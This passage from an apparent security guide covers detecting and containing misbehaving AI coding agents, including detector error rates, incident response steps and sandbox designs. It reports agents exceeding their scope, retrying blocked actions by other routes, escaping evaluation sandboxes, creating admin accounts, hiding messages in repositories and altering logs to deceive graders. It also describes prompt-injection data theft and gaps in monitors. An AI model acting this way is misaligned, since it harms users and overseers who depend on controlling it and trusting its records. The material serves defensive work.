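A bigger problem is that Sequeira and colleagues tested this version of the system on the same runs they had fitted it to. On held-out runs, the rule-based version allowed 87.1% of benign runs and blocked 93.2% of attacks, while a version with a trained classifier allowed only 69.1% and blocked 91.2%. At the rule-based version's rates, 7% of flags would be correct if one run in 100 were harmful, and less than 0.1% if one in 10,000 were.

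The trained version did better on a larger collection of 5,380 runs, where it allowed 96.4% of held-out benign runs. But when Sequeira and colleagues trained it on that collection and tested it on the original tasks, the figure fell to 64.4%. New kinds of task produced more false alarms, and agents in a real company receive new kinds of task all the time.

The test also differs from a company's fleet in other ways:

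- The original tasks supplied only 126 benign runs, shared among seven agents.
- The agents did jobs such as banking, travel booking and shopping with a fixed list of tools. A coding agent that can run any shell command behaves less predictably.
- The attacks were all prompt injections, so the rates do not cover dishonest users or agents that exceed their scope without an attacker.
- The agent itself reports where each value came from. Agent-Sentry checks some of these reports against the original text, but it still partly depends on them.

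A team can estimate its workload by running a detector on a few weeks of its past records and counting the false alarms.

### Questions to ask about each finding

The analyst can use the following questions to separate ordinary work from the different causes of harm.

1. **Who set the goal?** Find the request that led to the action. If the user asked for it, check whether that person had permission. In a session with several agents, go back to the original request. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* points out that one agent's instructions to another look like a user's request inside the second agent's log.
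2. **Was the action in scope?** A request for a result does not authorise every way of getting it. In a case from Anthropic's internal log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", and the agent tried to delete branches of code on the shared server. The user may have meant only the copies on the laptop.
3. **Did untrusted text come before it?** Read what entered the session shortly before the agent's behaviour changed, such as a web page, a package's documentation or a reply from an MCP server. The evidence is strong if that text contains the same unusual address, file name or account number as the agent's action.
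4. **Did it take effect?** A tool call shows only what the model requested. Check the target system to see whether the file left, the account exists or the data is gone. A blocked attempt may need no repair, but it still needs an explanation, and Snowflake's confirmed cases included blocked attempts.
5. **Did another attempt follow a block?** Look for the same goal pursued through a different tool or service. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an agent that could not upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site.

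The answers point to different next steps:

| Answers | Likely explanation | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| The user asked for the action and had permission | Ordinary work | Close the finding and write down why |
| The user asked for it without permission | Misuse or a stolen account | Pause the agent and restrict the account |
| The agent chose it, and no outside text suggested it | The agent exceeded its scope | Pause the agent, reverse the effects and narrow its permissions |
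| Outside text suggested it | Prompt injection | Pause the agent, save the text and find other agents that read it |
| The records cannot answer the questions | Unknown | Pause the agent if the action could do serious damage |

An investigation should continue even if the agent's purpose was innocent. In one of Fishbein's cases, an agent on a Mac needed a stored credential, so it wrote the entire contents of the Keychain to a temporary file. An attack is unlikely if the session log shows that the user asked for work that needed the credential and that no suspicious text appeared before the agent wrote the file. But the agent still exposed every secret in the Keychain to any program that could read the file. The team would have to delete the file, check what had opened it and decide which secrets to replace.

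Snowflake's reviewers must give a reason for every decision, and nobody can overwrite earlier decisions. This record helps when a closed finding turns out to be part of a larger incident. It also protects employees, because a flag alone does not prove wrongdoing.

### Which rules to tune

Fishbein recommends starting with the old rules that fire at high severity on routine agent work. Among the noisiest rules in Intezer's data, 77% to 99% of AI-related alerts were harmless. A team can reduce these alarms without losing much protection, but it should keep any rule for which a single correct alert could prevent serious damage.

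| May be tuned for known agents | Should keep firing |
|---|---|
| Ransomware alerts about a signed installer from the agent's maker | Copying a whole password store or the memory of the process that handles sign-ins |
| Reverse-shell alerts about an agent that tests ports on its own machine | Opening a tunnel from the machine to the internet |
| File-transfer alerts about an agent that unpacks its own tools | Disabling logs or security software, or changing the agent's own permissions |
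| Credential alerts about an agent that reads its own login token | Adding SSH keys, accounts or startup items |
| Alerts about the formatting of PowerShell commands in a known build task | Deleting data in bulk or sending company data to an unapproved service |

Several entries in the right-hand column resemble actions that Claude Code's "auto mode" blocks by default. In this mode, a language model reviews the agent's riskier actions in place of the user. Anthropic supplies more than 20 block rules, which a security team can use as a checklist.

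Agents doing legitimate work sometimes trigger these rules too. Fishbein describes a Cursor agent that copied the memory of a sensitive Windows process, probably while trying to fix a fault. Anyone who obtained the copy could still have extracted passwords from it, so the alert was worth investigating.

An exception should specify the program's signature, parent process, command and target. It should also have an expiry date, because agents change often. The team can lower the alert's severity but keep the underlying event, so a later hunt can find it.

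Exempting everything a trusted agent runs would also exempt what it runs when following injected instructions. Broad exceptions for a scripting language cause the same problem. Many Claude Code users had permission rules that allowed any Python or Node command, which in practice allows almost anything. Claude Code sets these rules aside when a user turns on auto mode.

According to Anthropic, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start with approval prompts bypassed, so an urgent alert for each one would overwhelm most teams. A weekly report may be enough for ordinary laptops, with immediate alerts for machines that hold credentials for live systems.

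After changing a rule, the team should replay past incidents and test cases to confirm that it still detects them.

### Review by a language model

*AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (Fuchs, 2026) cites a 2025 survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, in which two-thirds of security operations teams could not keep pace with their alerts. A language model can read a long session in seconds and, unlike a fixed rule, compare an action with the user's request.

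Claude Code's auto mode shows how such a review can work. A fast filter first gives a yes-or-no answer and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the same model looks again and reasons through the case before it decides. Anthropic measured the errors on three sets of actions:

| | Harmless actions blocked, from 10,000 real tool calls | Excessive actions missed, from 52 real cases | Attempts to send data out missed, from 1,000 synthetic cases |
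|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Filter and second review | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second review removed most of the false alarms but missed more dangerous actions. If one action in 10,000 were dangerous, about 2% of the final blocks would be correct at these rates, compared with 0.1% for the filter alone. The 17% comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 10% and 30%.

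In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model had recognised the danger but misjudged the user's consent. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. The model tended to treat a related request or an earlier approval as permission for the new action.

The reviewing model does not receive the agent's explanations or tool output. This prevents the agent from persuading the reviewer to make a bad decision and keeps most injected text out of the reviewer's input. However, the reviewer can't tell whether a job number came from a legitimate search or the agent invented it. An analyst also needs the tool output to determine whether untrusted text caused an action, so that question requires a separate review.

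Anthropic later compared auto mode with people. It hired 1,053 testers and replaced one permission prompt in each person's session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of the commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of them. People did worse in long sessions, refusing about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. The testers worked in an artificial environment where their own data was not at risk. The study is also weak evidence of how well a trained analyst would do, since an analyst investigates a few selected findings instead of clicking through dozens of prompts.

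Results are much worse on harder cases. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a stress test in which auto mode failed to stop 81.0% of unauthorised actions and wrongly blocked 19.8% of permitted ones. The test placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side to make the boundary difficult to judge. Some actions never reached the reviewing model because auto mode allows certain file changes automatically, but the miss rate was still 70.3% among the kinds of action the model does review.

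Small changes to the reviewer's instructions can also affect its accuracy. When Sequeira and colleagues used a language model as the only defence, it allowed 98.0% of benign runs and blocked 95.4% of attacks with a carefully tuned prompt. With an untuned prompt, the same model allowed 82.0% of benign runs and blocked 75.5% of attacks. They also warn that the model may accept a forged invoice that differs from a real one only in the account number.

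Each model review in the Agent-Sentry test took 1.2 seconds on average. Agent-Sentry sent 3.1% of decisions to the model in its best configuration on the larger collection, which cut the average delay to less than a tenth of a second per run. A team can save time and money the same way by using fixed rules for clear cases.

Session logs may contain secrets, so Snowflake removes sensitive data before a model reads the logs. If a final scan still finds sensitive data, Snowflake stops the review. It also records missing input and failed reviews as errors, because treating them as harmless would leave unnoticed gaps.

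These results support using a language model to sort findings, collect the relevant parts of a session and close routine cases from noisy rules. A person should still decide on findings from the rules that must keep firing. A person should also check a random sample of the closed cases, since the team would otherwise never learn what the model misses.

### When to pause

OpenAI aims for its monitors to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and the most severe alerts page the responsible teams at any hour. If those teams cannot conclusively show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI now expects them to pause the activity. The company is also working on a way to end an evaluation automatically if nobody responds.

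An earlier decision shows why the rule puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue. On 27 June 2026, responders investigated a port sweep in OpenAI's research systems and traced it to agents in a cybersecurity evaluation. The on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary, and the agents kept working until the package proxy failed a week later. Under the new rule, correctly tracing the sweep to the agents would not have been enough to let them continue, because the alert was real.

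The rule can work only for a small number of serious alerts. If a team spent 30 minutes on each of the 461 flags in the earlier example, it would need about 230 hours to find one harmful run. The rule also allows up to an hour between detection and a pause, which is a long time for a program that can start dozens of processes in ten seconds. Actions that could cause irreversible damage therefore need an automatic block.

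A limit on blocked actions can stop an agent that keeps attempting them. Claude Code's auto mode returns control to the user after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in one session. If no user is present, Claude Code ends the process.

### Pause the agent and its child processes

The first step in the response is to stop the agent without destroying evidence. A draft checklist from AI Investigations recommends suspending the process instead of killing it. A suspended process can't act but keeps its contents in memory. On Linux and macOS, the `STOP` signal suspends a process.

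Suspending the agent does not suspend the programs it started. The responder must also stop all the agent's descendant processes, or freeze the container or virtual machine they run in. Startup items may run outside the process tree, and cloud jobs or remote MCP servers may continue on other machines. The responder must also turn off any scheduler that would start a new copy of the agent.

If the full extent of the problem is unclear, EDR software can usually cut the machine's network connections while leaving it switched on. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre, a government body, suggests disabling the agent's tools or limiting them to read-only access. It also advises reversible containment, which makes it easier to pause an agent before the facts are certain.

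AI Investigations recommends revoking the agent's credentials before suspending it. That order makes sense if the agent is using a powerful credential on another system, or if someone may have copied the credential. With two responders, one can pause the agent's processes while the other revokes its credentials. Neither step should wait for the team to finish collecting evidence.

### Preserve session files and memory

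Practical DevSecOps, a training company, notes that most MCP servers do not keep the text the model was working with, so responders have to collect it before the session ends.

AI Investigations recommends collecting evidence in this order:

1. The live session, including the conversation and open tasks.
2. The memory of the suspended processes.
3. Session files, settings and other local files.
4. The model provider's logs.
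5. Records from the tools and services that the agent used.
6. Files, accounts and messages that the agent left elsewhere.

The team should record who collected each item and when, and calculate a cryptographic hash so that it can later show that nobody changed the copy.

Kramer (2026), in *Blacklight*, a guide and toolkit from the security company SpecterOps, lists where several agents keep their records. The paths below are inside the user's home folder, and may change in later versions:

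| Agent | Sessions and history | Settings and permissions |
|---|---|---|
| Codex CLI | `.codex/sessions/`, `.codex/archived_sessions/`, `.codex/history.jsonl` | `.codex/config.toml`, `.codex/rules/` |
| Claude Code | `.claude/projects/`, `.claude/sessions/`, `.claude/history.jsonl` | `.claude/settings.json`, `.claude.json` |
| Cursor | `.cursor/chats/`, `.cursor/prompt_history.json` | `.cursor/cli-config.json`, `.cursor/mcp.json` |
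| Google's Antigravity CLI | `.gemini/antigravity-cli/conversations/`, `.gemini/antigravity-cli/history.jsonl` | `settings.json` and `mcp_config.json` in `.gemini/antigravity-cli/` |

Session files can show what the user asked for and which commands the agent ran. Settings show which approvals it needed and which tools it could use. Cursor and Antigravity keep some conversations in SQLite databases, so the responder should copy the whole folder, including any temporary database files that hold recent changes. Resuming the session to read it would alter the evidence.

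Responders may also need to prove that a program opened a particular file. Kramer warns that a record of a file change does not prove that anybody read the file. On Windows, Security Event 4663 can provide that proof if administrators have turned on file auditing for the path. The usual macOS file events show only changes, so the team needs the richer records from Apple's Endpoint Security system. On Linux, osquery can record file access, but the volume may be high. The team has to set up all of these before an incident.

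The copies should go to restricted storage, and investigators should compare them with the provider's audit logs. OpenAI found that some of its models had tried to erase or alter their outputs and message logs to deceive automated graders. None of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors used.

AI Investigations advises responders not to ask the agent for an explanation until they have preserved the evidence. The answer would add text to the session and could influence how people interpret the earlier events.

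### Revoke credentials

The team should list every credential the agent could reach, including cloud keys, SSH keys, email access and MCP server tokens. Practical DevSecOps recommends this full list because an agent can read hundreds of documents in a few minutes, and the logs may not show every one.

Changing a password may leave other access in place. Reco, a security vendor, warns that saved sessions and refresh tokens, which programs use to obtain new access tokens, can remain valid if revocation is incomplete. The responder should end active sessions, remove the agent's permission in each connected application and confirm that the old credential no longer works.

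If the agent reached a key that a service uses to sign tokens, the team has to replace the key as well as the tokens, because anyone with the key can create new tokens.

### Check what the agent left behind

Startup items, accounts, cloud machines, network routes and edited instruction files can remain after the agent is stopped. The team can use the session log to list the changes it expects to find, but scripts can make changes that the log does not record. The team should therefore compare the machine and its cloud accounts with a known good state.

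OpenAI's clean-up shows how much agents can leave behind. On 20 July its responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages, and shut down six groups of containers. Before the clean-up, agents in a later run had regained administrator access using files that earlier agents had left in a readable part of the package proxy's cache. They could do this without any earlier program still running.

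OpenAI removed the known changes and rebuilt the affected systems. Rebuilding is safer if an agent had administrator rights, because the agent could have altered the tools that responders use to inspect the machine.

### Find other affected runs

The team then searches its records for other runs that could have had the same problem. If the cause was injected text or a tampered tool, it looks for runs that loaded the same text or tool. If an agent exceeded its scope without an attacker, it looks for runs with the same model, instructions or type of task. After misuse or theft, it looks for other sessions under the same account or with the same credentials.

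The team should include runs that raised no alert in its investigation, and look for shared storage that agents could have used to exchange files or instructions. If the team finds another active run, it should pause that run before continuing.

### Decide whether to restart

A restart is safe only if the team understands how the incident happened and has closed more than just the route the agent used. In early July, OpenAI took its compromised package proxy offline, removed the shared credential from new research runs and blocked the known weak paths. It resumed cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July, and the next day agents reached the internet through the rebuilt proxy.

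OpenAI now decides separately for each type of work whether a model can run again. The model's environment, network access, instructions and monitoring must first meet set conditions. Lower-risk cybersecurity evaluations that were not involved in the incident do not restart automatically.

The person who approves a restart should have evidence that the old credentials no longer work, that no unexplained accounts or startup items remain, and that a test of the original behaviour now triggers a block and an alert. The first run after the restart can use narrower permissions and test data. OpenAI is defining who may pause work, isolate systems, notify affected companies and approve a restart, so that on-call staff don't have to decide this during an incident.

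## Separating the agent from the host machine

A boundary between the agent and its host, the machine on which it runs, limits the damage until somebody can pause the agent. Three questions help a team judge such a boundary:

1. What does the agent's code share with the host? A flaw in a shared part, such as the kernel, may let the code out.
2. What can the code touch? This covers every file, device and account that somebody has made available inside the boundary.
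3. What survives between runs? A leftover file can mislead the next agent or run later on the developer's own machine.

A sandbox's strength in one area does not make up for a weakness in another. In *Your AI Agent Will Run Untrusted Code. Now What?*, Cohen and Fogel (2026) compared 14 sandboxes for the company Pillar Security and concluded that a microVM with Amazon cloud credentials inside is hardly safer than an ordinary container with the same credentials.

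### Permission prompts

A permission prompt does not separate the agent from the host machine. The agent's own program asks the user before it runs a command, and an approved command runs with all the user's rights. Prompts use no extra memory and break no software, but they take time and people stop reading them. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that users approved about 93% of Claude Code's prompts. Most of those requests were probably harmless, so the figure does not prove that users were careless. However, Anthropic's testers also let through most of the dangerous commands they saw.

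A prompt can't stop anything that happens before it appears, so Claude Code now reads a project's settings only after the user has accepted the project folder.

### Process limits in the operating system

The operating system can refuse an action even if the agent's program has approved it. Coding agents use several tools for this:

- Seatbelt, part of macOS, limits which files and network connections a program can use.
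- Landlock, part of the Linux kernel, limits a program's access to files.
- seccomp, also part of the Linux kernel, blocks chosen system calls.
- bubblewrap starts a Linux program with a restricted view of the machine's files, processes and network.

Claude Code uses Seatbelt and bubblewrap. Cursor uses Seatbelt on Macs and Landlock with seccomp on Linux, according to *Let's discuss sandbox isolation* (Shayon, 2026).

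These limits add little overhead because no second operating system has to start or stay in memory. The main drawback is compatibility, since a tool that writes outside the workspace or needs the network fails until someone grants an exception. The limits also save time by removing many permission prompts. Anthropic saw 84% fewer prompts with its sandbox, and Shayon reports about 40% fewer interruptions for Cursor, though neither figure measures safety.

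The agent still shares the host's kernel and the user's account, and often most of the user's files. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's sandbox allows reads, limits writes to the workspace and blocks the network by default. Cohen and Fogel, however, say it limits reads to the working folder. A team can check its own version by putting a harmless file in the home folder and asking the agent to read it.

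The sandbox may also be optional. A process outside Claude Code's sandbox decides whether to sandbox each command, so an injected instruction or a careless approval can let a command run unsandboxed. In February 2026, Shayon found that Claude Code and Gemini CLI came with their sandboxes turned off, while Codex CLI limited writes and disabled the network by default.

### Containers

A container holds a program and the files it needs, and gives the program its own view of the machine. On Linux, namespaces hide other processes, files and network interfaces, and control groups limit memory and processor use. The program still makes its system calls to the host's kernel.

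Shayon counts roughly 340 Linux system calls. Docker, the most widely used container software, blocks 40 to 50 of them by default. A container can therefore still use about 300, and a flaw in how the kernel handles any of them could expose the host and its other containers.

*Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020), a paper by engineers at Amazon Web Services, says that containers start in milliseconds and add little overhead. Stricter filtering of system calls would make containers safer but break more software. The paper cites a finding that a typical installation of Ubuntu, a version of Linux, needs 224 different system calls.

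Some settings make a container much weaker. Docker's "privileged" mode removes the system-call filter and the limits on devices and administrator powers. Developers sometimes turn it on to build a second sandbox inside the container, but Shayon warns that the result may be weaker than one ordinary container. By default, Kubernetes gives each pod (a group of containers that run together) a token for the cluster's control interface, which most agent pods do not need (Red Hat, *Every layer counts*, 2026).

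### Control of the host's container service

Coding agents often need to build and start containers. The quickest way to allow this is to mount the host's Docker socket inside the agent's container. The socket is a special file through which programs send requests to the Docker service.

Mounting the container service's socket inside the agent's container defeats the boundary, because the service runs outside the container, usually with administrator rights. An agent that can send it requests can have it start another container with access to the host's files. This requires no kernel flaw, because the service is working as designed. Mounting the socket as read-only does not help, since that protects the socket file but does not limit the requests sent through it.

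Docker's *Isolation layers* acknowledges that a mounted Docker socket gives the agent full access to the user's environment. Docker Sandboxes, the company's product for coding agents, therefore runs a separate Docker service inside each agent's microVM. Local MCP servers registered through Docker's gateway are an exception. They run on the host, and any container they start uses the host's Docker service.

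### gVisor

gVisor is open-source software that puts a second kernel between a container and the host. This kernel, the Sentry, is an ordinary program. Shayon describes how it handles a system call:

1. gVisor intercepts the call before the host's kernel can act on it.
2. The Sentry carries out the call with its own code, which covers about 200 Linux system calls.
3. If the Sentry needs help from the host, it uses a restricted set of about 70 system calls. A separate process, the Gofer, handles files.

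An attacker would first have to take control of the Sentry and then escape through that smaller set of calls.

Interception takes time. In measurements that gVisor (2021) published from the Chinese company Ant, it added enough work to raise the basic cost of a call from about 70 to 800 nanoseconds. The extra processor time is therefore roughly:

extra seconds per second of work = system calls per second × 0.00000073

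Under gVisor, a program that makes 10,000 system calls a second loses about 0.7% of its time to overhead, and one that makes 200,000 loses about 15%. After tuning, 70% of Ant's applications had less than 1% overhead and another 25% had less than 3%. Those applications were not coding agents, and gVisor has since changed its default method of intercepting system calls.

gVisor's *Performance Guide* reports no penalty for pure computation and a small, mostly fixed memory cost for each sandbox. Work with many small file or network operations suffers most. This matters to coding agents, which search large projects and install packages with thousands of files. Folders mounted from the host add to the delay because gVisor checks for outside changes on every access, as Google Cloud explains.

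The Sentry's code does not behave exactly like Linux, so some programs fail. *Scaling Agentic-RL Sandboxes to the Millions with gVisor at Tencent* (Tan, Liu and Chen, 2026) compared 74,379 coding test cases under gVisor and runc, the standard program for running containers. At first, 85.18% passed under gVisor and 86.78% under runc. After the engineers fixed the faults they found, gVisor's pass rate rose to 86.91%. One fault made the terminal program tmux use 96.6% of a processor core, compared with almost nothing under runc. About 13% of cases failed even under runc, so a team that tests only gVisor could blame it for failures that have other causes.

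### MicroVMs

A microVM has its own kernel, so an attacker who breaks that kernel is still inside the virtual machine. The processor's virtualisation features keep the virtual machine's memory separate from the host's. The virtual machine and the host still share the processor, the part of the host's kernel that manages virtual machines, and a monitor program that supplies virtual disks and network cards.

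Firecracker is the monitor Amazon built for its cloud functions. It has about 50,000 lines of code, compared with more than 1.4 million in QEMU, an older and more flexible monitor. A wrapper called the jailer limits Firecracker to 24 system calls and a short list of device commands, in case code in the microVM takes control of it.

Agache and colleagues report that Firecracker starts an application in under 125 milliseconds, adds less than 5 MB of memory per microVM and can create up to 150 microVMs per second on one host. The 5 MB does not include the memory that the agent and its kernel use. A service that can't wait even 125 milliseconds can keep some microVMs ready:

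average number kept ready = starts per second × start time in seconds

At eight starts a second, Firecracker needs one spare. A virtual machine that takes three seconds to start would need 24.

Real services also have to set up a network and deliver the software. manveerc (2026), in *AI agent sandboxing in 2026*, cites research in which network set-up increased start-up time by up to 263% when about 400 sandboxes started together. Firecracker's figures don't apply to every microVM, and Docker's *The Untrusted Autonomous Workload* (2026) notes that Docker uses a different monitor. The paper describes a website build that took 105 seconds on the host and 89 seconds in a Docker sandbox. The difference was within the normal variation between runs, so the test shows only that the sandbox caused no large slowdown.

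The same build ended with an error because one component expected smaller memory pages than the virtual machine used on an Apple computer. Firecracker cannot pass a graphics processor through to an agent or run Windows without significant changes, though other virtual machine monitors support graphics processors. MicroVMs also need virtualisation support, which ordinary cloud machines may not provide. Tan and colleagues chose gVisor partly because of this requirement.

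For hunters, the main drawback of running an agent in a virtual machine is that the host's EDR software can't monitor activity inside it. When Anthropic's Cowork runs in its virtual machine, the EDR records one opaque process instead of individual commands and file reads. Administrators can retrieve event logs afterwards, but Anthropic acknowledges that this does not replace live monitoring. A team should install a sensor in its microVMs and check that the records reach the central store before moving agents into them.

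### A separate machine

An agent running on another computer does not share a kernel, memory or local files with the user's machine. For example, Claude runs code in the claude.ai chat service inside a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers and has no access to the user's disk.

A dedicated machine can run almost any software, but it is expensive to buy and maintain, and rebuilding it usually takes far longer than starting a microVM. It may also share networks, accounts and storage with the rest of the company. If the machine holds an SSH key for the company's live systems, the agent can still reach them.

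| Boundary | What the agent still shares with the host | What it is enough for |
|---|---|---|
| Permission prompts | Everything the user can reach | Occasional actions that a knowledgeable user checks |
| Process limits | The kernel, the user's account and readable files | A careless or misled agent that works on trusted code |
| Container | The kernel and mounted files | Code that the team has reviewed |
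| gVisor | A reduced part of the kernel and mounted files | Many short jobs with untrusted code |
| MicroVM | The processor, virtualisation software and mounted files | Hostile code and unattended agents |
| Separate machine | Connected networks, accounts and storage | Code that may attack the boundary itself |

### Which files to mount

In February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine work. One step in the prompt sent the employee's Amazon credentials to an outside address. Claude completed the theft in 24 of 25 repeat runs. The instruction had come from the user, so the model's safeguards had nothing unusual to detect. Anthropic concluded that only the environment could reliably stop such a theft, by keeping the credentials out of Claude's reach and blocking the upload.

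A sandbox should therefore contain the workspace and as little else as possible. The home folder holds SSH keys, cloud credentials, browser data and the agents' own settings, so it should stay outside. Docker offers three ways to provide a workspace:

- With no mount, the agent works on files inside the sandbox and does not receive the host's project folder.
- With a direct mount, the agent edits the developer's real files, and each change appears on the host immediately.
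- In clone mode, the agent can read the original project but makes its changes in a private copy. They reach the host only when the developer fetches them.

Clone mode protects the project from changes, but the agent can still read every file in the project folder, including files that Git ignores, such as a `.env` file of passwords. Secrets should therefore be stored outside that folder.

Links can also lead out of a mounted folder. A symbolic link points to another path, so the sandbox must find the real destination before allowing or denying access. A hard link is a second name for an existing file. Docker warns that a hard link in a directly mounted workspace can let the agent read and change a file outside it, because the access check covers only the path inside the workspace.

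### Files that affect later sessions

Some workspace files run automatically during ordinary work on the host. Git hooks run when the developer commits or pushes code, and build files run during installation. Code editors may start tasks when someone opens a folder, and agents may load hooks and startup commands from `.claude/` or `.codex/`. An agent that edits these files in a microVM can cause code to run on the host later without breaching the microVM.

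The team can reduce this risk in several ways:

- Mount Git hooks, editor tasks and agent settings as read-only unless the task requires changes to them.
- Use clone mode for unfamiliar projects, and review the changes like a stranger's contribution.
- Check `.git/hooks/` separately after a direct-mount session, because `git diff` does not show it.
- Run the first build after a session in a sandbox too.

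Instruction and memory files need the same care, even though they may contain only text.

### Discarding the environment

Deleting the environment after each task removes any altered programs, background processes and stolen data that remain inside. Stopping it may not be enough, since a Docker sandbox, for example, keeps its files through restarts until the user deletes it.

gVisor can place a temporary layer over the file system and keep all changes in memory, which leaves the host's files unmodified. A large build then needs more memory. Amazon's Lambda service takes a middle course to save start-up time. It reuses a microVM for repeated runs of one customer function and replaces it after at most 12 hours. That is reasonable for one customer's code, but a build service should not reuse a microVM for changes from different outsiders.

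Shared storage can undo the benefit of deleting a sandbox, as OpenAI found with its package cache. Docker also shares a folder of skills between the host and some agents by default, even when the user mounts no workspace. The team should list every cache, folder and account that remains after the sandbox is gone, and make each one read-only or give each task its own copy.

Deleting the sandbox also destroys evidence. Logs should be copied out of the sandbox while the agent works, and an alert should pause automatic deletion until a responder has copied the evidence needed for the investigation.

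### Scoring a sandbox

Vendors use the word "sandbox" for everything from a permission setting to a virtual machine. georgebuilds, in *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy*, proposes a common way to compare them. The taxonomy dates from March 2026 and is still under community review. It divides a sandbox into seven layers and scores the strength of each from 0 to 4:

| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | No protection |
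| 1 | The agent's program can ignore or get around the limit |
| 2 | Separate software enforces the limit, and an operator can change it |
| 3 | The kernel enforces the limit, and nobody can weaken it during the session |
| 4 | Hardware separates the resource, or the resource does not exist inside the sandbox |

A second score, from 0 to 3, measures how precisely an operator can set the limit. The taxonomy also records which systems a product runs on. The next table gives the strength scores for Claude Code and E2B, a cloud service that runs agents' code in Firecracker microVMs. A dash means the product does not address the layer.

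| Layer | Question | E2B | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Compute isolation | What separates the agent from the host? | 4 | 3 |
| 2. Resource limits | Can it use up memory, disk or processor time? | 4 | – |
| 3. File boundary | What can it read and change? | 4 | 3 |
| 4. Network boundary | What can it contact? | 2 | 3 |
| 5. Credentials | Can it see secrets? | 1 | 1 |
| 6. Action control | Can it perform destructive operations? | – | 2 |
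| 7. Records | Can the team see what it did? | 1 | 2 |

TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring* explains that the taxonomy counts data theft as addressed only if the file, network and credential layers all score at least 2. Both products fail because they score below 2 for credentials, even though E2B has the highest score for compute isolation. Users can combine products and take the higher score for each layer. Adding Warden, a tool that controls agents' actions, raises E2B's credential score to 2, so the combination passes.

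That pass does not prove that the combination works, because taking the higher score assumes that every action goes through both products, and a local MCP server might run outside one of them. TechRadar's article, by the chief executive of the software company Coder, says that nearly all the published scores are based on documentation, not tests. The project's scoring guide, *Agent Sandbox Taxonomy (AST)*, calls such scores preliminary and advises hands-on checks for any score of 3 or more.

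Settings also matter, because under the guide's rules a layer that can be bypassed scores at most 1. Claude Code has a 3 for compute isolation but can sometimes run commands outside its sandbox, so a strict reading might reduce that score to 1. Barriers with the same score can also be very different. gVisor and a Seatbelt sandbox can both score 3, though programs under Seatbelt still use the host's kernel directly.

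The scores do not measure what happens after a boundary fails. A product can score well for record-keeping even if an alert takes days to reach anyone, and no layer covers pausing the agent or replacing its credentials. A team can use the taxonomy to find missing protections, but it still has to test the environment it has built.

### An assistant on a developer's laptop

When a developer supervises an agent working on the company's own code, mistakes and injected text are more likely than an attack on the kernel, so process limits are a sensible choice. Administrators should turn these limits on for everyone and, where the agent allows it, disable the option to run commands outside the sandbox.

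The agent should be able to write to the workspace, but not to the workspace's Git hooks or the agent's own settings. The sandbox should block reads of `~/.ssh`, `~/.aws`, browser data and similar folders, and the agent should need permission to contact new addresses. The laptop's EDR can still record each process, so the endpoint hunts still work.

The developer should switch to a microVM with a private clone before turning off permission prompts, leaving the agent unattended or opening an unfamiliar project. The first two are riskier because nobody checks each command, and the third because the project may contain hostile code.

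### An agent that builds outside contributors' code

Build scripts and package installers run code that the contributor chose, so the team has to plan for a hostile program even if the agent behaves perfectly. Each contribution should get a new microVM on a server with no signing keys, deployment credentials or other customers' data.

If the build needs containers, the microVM should have its own Docker service. On Kubernetes, the team should also turn off the automatic access token. If the team's cloud provider does not support microVMs, gVisor is a good alternative, but the team should first run its usual builds under both gVisor and runc to find compatibility problems.

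Contributions should not share a writable cache, because one could alter packages that the next one uses. The microVM should send out only logs, test results and build files, and the team should treat all of them as untrusted. After somebody reviews the change, a separate environment can rebuild, sign and publish it. The team then deletes the microVM.

### An evaluation of a model with strong cyber skills

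In a test of hacking skills, the model may attack the sandbox as well as the intended target. Huang (2026), in *MAESTRO Analysis of OpenAI and Anthropic Agent Hacking Incidents*, attributes one of two recent evaluation escapes to an operational failure and the other to an alignment failure. The sandbox should therefore keep the model confined even if it ignores its instructions, and staff should check the configuration before every series of runs.

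The safest practical choice is a new microVM for each run, on dedicated machines with no company accounts or links to live systems. Staff should install the tools in advance and mount nothing from the host. Each microVM can write its results to its own virtual disk, which staff copy after the run and examine in another isolated environment. Firecracker, a program that runs microVMs, gives them virtual disks instead of shared folders because file-sharing software would expose more of the host's kernel. To reduce the risk of one program inferring another's data, Agache and colleagues recommend in their Firecracker paper turning off simultaneous multithreading, which lets two programs share a processor core.

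Red Hat advises designing each layer on the assumption that the one above it has already failed. For an evaluation, the host should therefore run no valuable work, and monitoring and the control that stops a run should be on a different machine. CrowdStrike's *Secure Agent Harness Execution* describes seven independent layers of control and reports that none of the company's own hacking agents has escaped. That record covers only CrowdStrike's tests, so another team should test its own environment before it switches off a model's safeguards. The machines should connect only to the simulated targets and the few services the test needs, since a virtual machine with an open internet connection failed to contain AISI's agents.

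## Restricting network access and credentials

An agent can do harm from inside its sandbox if it can contact the wrong service or use a powerful account, so a team has to limit the agent's network connections and credentials as well as what the sandbox shares with the host.

### The lethal trifecta

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data through an agent:

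- access to private data;
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning text or images that an attacker can influence;
- a way to send data out.

The attacker uses prompt injection to make the agent read the private data and send it out. One tool can supply all three capabilities. Willison's example is GitHub's MCP server, which could read public issues (reports that anyone can file), read private code, and publish that code in a proposed change. Docker's assistant, Gordon, had the same weakness. Hidden instructions could make it send chat history and build logs to an attacker's server, according to Hackread's *Docker Fixes ‘Ask Gordon’ AI Flaw That Enabled Metadata-Based Attacks*.

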